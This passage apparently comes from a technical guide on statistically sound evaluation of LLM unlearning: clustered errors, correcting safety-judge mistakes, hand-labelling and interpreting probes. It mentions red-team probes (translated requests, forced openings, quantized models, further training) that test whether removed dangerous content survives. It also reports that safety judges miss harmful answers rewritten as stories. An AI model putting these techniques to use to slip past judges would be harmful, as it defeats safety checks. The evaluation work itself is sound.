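*Language Model Maps for Prompt-Response Distributions via Log-Likelihood Vectors* (2026) shows for a related estimate that, with a fixed total number of answers, one answer per prompt gives the lowest variance if new prompts take no effort to produce. But writing good test prompts takes work, and the developer needs repeated answers to each prompt to estimate ρ and leak@k, so ten answers per prompt is a compromise.

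Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a more direct calculation that doesn't need a separate estimate of ρ:

clustered standard error = √[ordinary standard error² + (1/N²) × sum of (s − average)(s′ − average)]

Here s and s′ are the scores of two different answers in the same cluster, and the sum counts each pair in both orders. Ignoring clusters can make results look much more precise than they are. On a reading test with several questions per passage, the clustered standard error was about three times the ordinary one.

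Prompts can form clusters too. Miller also analysed a mathematics test of 250 questions, each written in ten languages, and found that treating all 2,500 versions as independent understated the standard error by nearly half. If the developer's 3,000 prompts were ten wordings each of 300 requests, and answers to the same request had a correlation of 0.3, the test would again be only as precise as one with about 980 independent answers. The cluster should therefore be the request, or the source document if several requests come from one.

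More answers per prompt do narrow the interval if the claim concerns only a fixed list of prompts. NIST, the US standards agency, distinguishes accuracy on a particular benchmark from accuracy on questions in general, and notes that the two need different estimates of uncertainty. For a fixed list of 300 prompts with 100 answers each, the interval around the observed 8% would be about ±0.3 points, compared with ±1.7 for all prompts of the same kind. The narrower interval doesn't cover prompts outside the list, which users can also send.

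Published results often leave unclear whether they count prompts or responses. The model card for Anthropic's Claude 2, which Kaur discusses, reported that 4 of 328 prompts produced a response more harmful than a fixed refusal. Anthropic had sampled five responses per prompt but didn't report how many of the 1,640 responses were harmful. Readers can estimate the share of prompts that produced a harmful response, but not the generation rate.

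### Correcting for the judge's mistakes

The judge in the invented test catches 90% of dangerous answers (its sensitivity) and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones (its false-positive rate). The share it flags is therefore

observed rate = 0.90 × true rate + 0.05 × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (observed rate − false-positive rate) / (sensitivity − false-positive rate)

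The true rate is (0.08 − 0.05)/0.85, or about 3.5%, for the original model and (0.055 − 0.05)/0.85, or about 0.6%, for the treated model. The true rate fell by more than four fifths, but the observed rate fell by less than a third because most of the flags on both models were false alarms, which unlearning did not reduce.

This correction comes from epidemiology, where it is called the Rogan-Gladen estimator. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to language-model judges and include the uncertainty in the judge's own error rates:

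variance of the true rate = [p(1 − p)/n + (1 − r)² × f(1 − f)/m₀ + r² × s(1 − s)/m₁] / (s − f)²

Here p is the observed rate, r the corrected rate, s the sensitivity and f the false-positive rate. The developer estimates f from m₀ hand-labelled harmless answers and s from m₁ dangerous ones. The equivalent number of independent answers is a reasonable approximation for n.

When dangerous answers are rare, the false-positive term is the largest. If the developer estimates the judge's 5% false-positive rate from 1,000 harmless answers, that term is about seven times as large as the term for sampling the model. The treated model's true rate could then be anywhere from 0% to 2.3%, even after 30,000 answers. If the judge's own sampling error is negligible, the formula of Lee and colleagues implies that the developer could cut the variance to about one eleventh, with the same number of labels, by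 hand-labelling a random set of answers and ignoring the judge. Lee and colleagues find that judges help most when the true rate is near 50%, far from the rates in most safety tests.

### Hand labels from every model

The correction also assumes the judge makes mistakes at the same rates on every model. Suppose the treated model writes shorter, vaguer answers, and the judge wrongly flags only 3% of the harmless ones. The observed 5.5% would then correspond to a true rate of 2.9%, so most of the apparent improvement would disappear. A developer who measured the judge's errors only on the original model would still report 0.6%.

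In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) found that this problem reversed a comparison between two models. Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B on a set of biology questions. Correcting the results with one set of error rates for both models put Gemma 33 points behind with one judge and 22 points behind with another, and both 95% intervals excluded zero. The judges graded Qwen's answers much more accurately than Gemma's. Using separate labels for each model and a more stable estimator correctly put Gemma ahead but overstated its lead. These judges graded correctness rather than danger, but *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found that safety judges validated on one model also do worse on others.

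Unlearning often changes the style of answers, which can be enough to make a judge mislabel them. *Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour and colleagues, 2025) tested four safety judges on 50 harmful and 50 harmless answers. The judges missed 2% to 50% of the harmful answers and wrongly flagged 10% to 22% of the harmless ones. When another model rewrote the answers as stories, one judge's miss rate rose from 12% to 36%, although a human annotator still gave every answer its original label. With only 50 answers in each group, the exact percentages are uncertain.

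*How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) reports that the same judge, a classifier from the HarmBench project, missed 2.6% of harmful answers, while three general-purpose models missed between 35% and 94%. A developer therefore can't rely on a judge's published error rates.

Adding more model judges is a poor substitute for hand labels. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that nine models made such similar mistakes that together they gave about as much information as two independent judges. Asking the same judge repeatedly helps even less. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) found on one benchmark that ten repeated ratings of an item gave as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ratings.

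Instead of estimating the judge's error rates, the developer can use the judge to decide which answers people should check:

1. For each model, draw 500 flagged answers and 1,000 unflagged answers at random.
2. Mix the answers from all the models and hide which model wrote each one.
3. Have two people label every answer using the same written definition of "dangerous", with a third to settle disagreements.
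4. For each model, compute

true rate = (share flagged) × (share of checked flagged answers that are dangerous) + (share not flagged) × (share of checked unflagged answers that are dangerous)

| Model | Flagged by the judge | True rate, from the error rates | Dangerous among 500 flagged | Dangerous among 1,000 unflagged | True rate, from the labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 8.0% | 3.5% | 199 | 4 | 3.6% |
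| Neutral training | 7.6% | 3.1% | 181 | 3 | 3.0% |
| Treated | 5.5% | 0.6% | 48 | 1 | 0.6% |
| Reference | 5.3% | 0.4% | 30 | 0 | 0.3% |

The estimate for the treated model is 0.055 × 48/500 + 0.945 × 1/1,000, or about 0.6%. The 95% interval is roughly 0.4% to 1.1%, much narrower than the 0% to 2.3% from the error-rate formula. Most of the uncertainty comes from the unflagged answers, where one more or one fewer dangerous answer changes the estimate by about 0.1 percentage points. Even if none of the 1,000 unflagged answers checked were dangerous, as with the reference model, the upper bound on the rate of dangerous answers among unflagged ones would be about 3 in 1,000.

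The developer can compute the intervals by adapting a procedure from *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which resampled whole papers and the judge's error rates 10,000 times. The developer would resample whole prompts, keeping all the models' answers to each prompt together, and would also resample the hand labels.

The treated model's rate is about 2.4 points lower than the neutrally trained model's, with an interval of roughly 1.7 to 3.2. The gap to the original model is larger, so the results support the first half of the claim. The difference between the treated model and the reference model is too small for this test to distinguish from chance. The treated model's remaining dangerous answers may therefore be guesses or come from other training data.

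All of this describes one training run. A claim about the unlearning method would need several runs with different random seeds.

### Checking the harmless questions

Each model answers the 3,000 harmless questions once, and the developer scores the answers against a key. The model with neutral training gets 88.0% right and the treated model gets 87.2%, a drop of 0.8 points. If the developer treated the two scores as independent, the 95% interval for the difference would run from a gain of 0.9 points to a loss of 2.5, too wide to support the claim that the loss is at most 2 points.

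But both models answered the same questions, and a question that is hard for one is usually hard for the other. Miller therefore recommends computing the difference on each question and then the standard error of those differences. Suppose the neutral model alone is right on 102 questions and the treated model alone is right on 78. The treated model still scores 0.8 points lower on average, but the interval now runs from a 0.1-point gain to a 1.7-point loss, so the claim passes. The original model scored the same as the neutral one, with a similar pattern of disagreements. *evalci* (2026) is a software library for paired and clustered comparisons.

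The whole interval has to stay within the allowed loss. With 300 questions and the same pattern of results, the difference would not be statistically significant, but the data would be compatible with a loss of 3.6 points. A developer could then report "no significant harm" mainly because the test was small.

### Reading the results together

The developer also runs probes, such as extraction strength and brief further training, on the treated and reference models. A probe's format can change its result. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* reports one experiment in which further training restored nearly all of the base model's accuracy when the unlearned model's answer was read from the probabilities of the option letters, but hardly any when it was read from the option text. A probe for a chatbot should therefore also test free-form answers.

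In the table, "higher" and "lower" mean compared with the original model unless another model is named. The loss is the ordinary loss on the forget set, and a high probe score suggests that the model still has the content.

| Loss on the forget set | Generation rate | Probe scores | Harmless prompts | Most likely meaning | Test that would decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher | Lower | Close to the reference model | Unchanged | The content is gone, or these probes can't reach it | Other probes, including further training on related text that doesn't contain the answers |
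| Higher | Lower | Well above the reference model | Unchanged | The model still has the content but rarely writes it | Translated requests, forced openings and a 4-bit version |
| Higher | Unchanged | Well above the reference model | Unchanged | Only the listed wording, or only answers to the training prompts, became rarer | Sampled answers to the forget-set questions: if they are still dangerous, paraphrases have survived; if not, suppression didn't spread to new prompts |
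| Almost unchanged | Lower | Well above the reference model | Unchanged | The model learned to begin with a refusal | The loss at each position, and answers after a forced opening |
| Slightly higher, as after neutral training | Lower, as after neutral training | Similar to the model with neutral training | Unchanged | Further training of any kind caused the change | Longer neutral training, and the same forget objective on harmless text |
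| Much higher | Lower | Low | Worse on all subjects | The training damaged the model | Counts of refusals and gibberish, and the loss on unrelated text |
| Higher | Lower | Low | Worse only near the topic | The model lost a whole subject along with the dangerous content | Harmless questions at increasing distance from the topic |
| Far above the reference model | Far below the reference model | Below the reference model | Unchanged | The model avoids the content more than one that never saw it | A comparison of both models' answers, for example with FADE |
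| Lower | Higher | Higher | Unchanged | Ordinary training taught the model to write the text | A repeat run with zero weight on the dangerous tokens |
| Lower | Lower | High | Unchanged | The model predicts the text better but writes it only under certain conditions, such as after a marker | Prompts that resemble the training marker, instructions or format |
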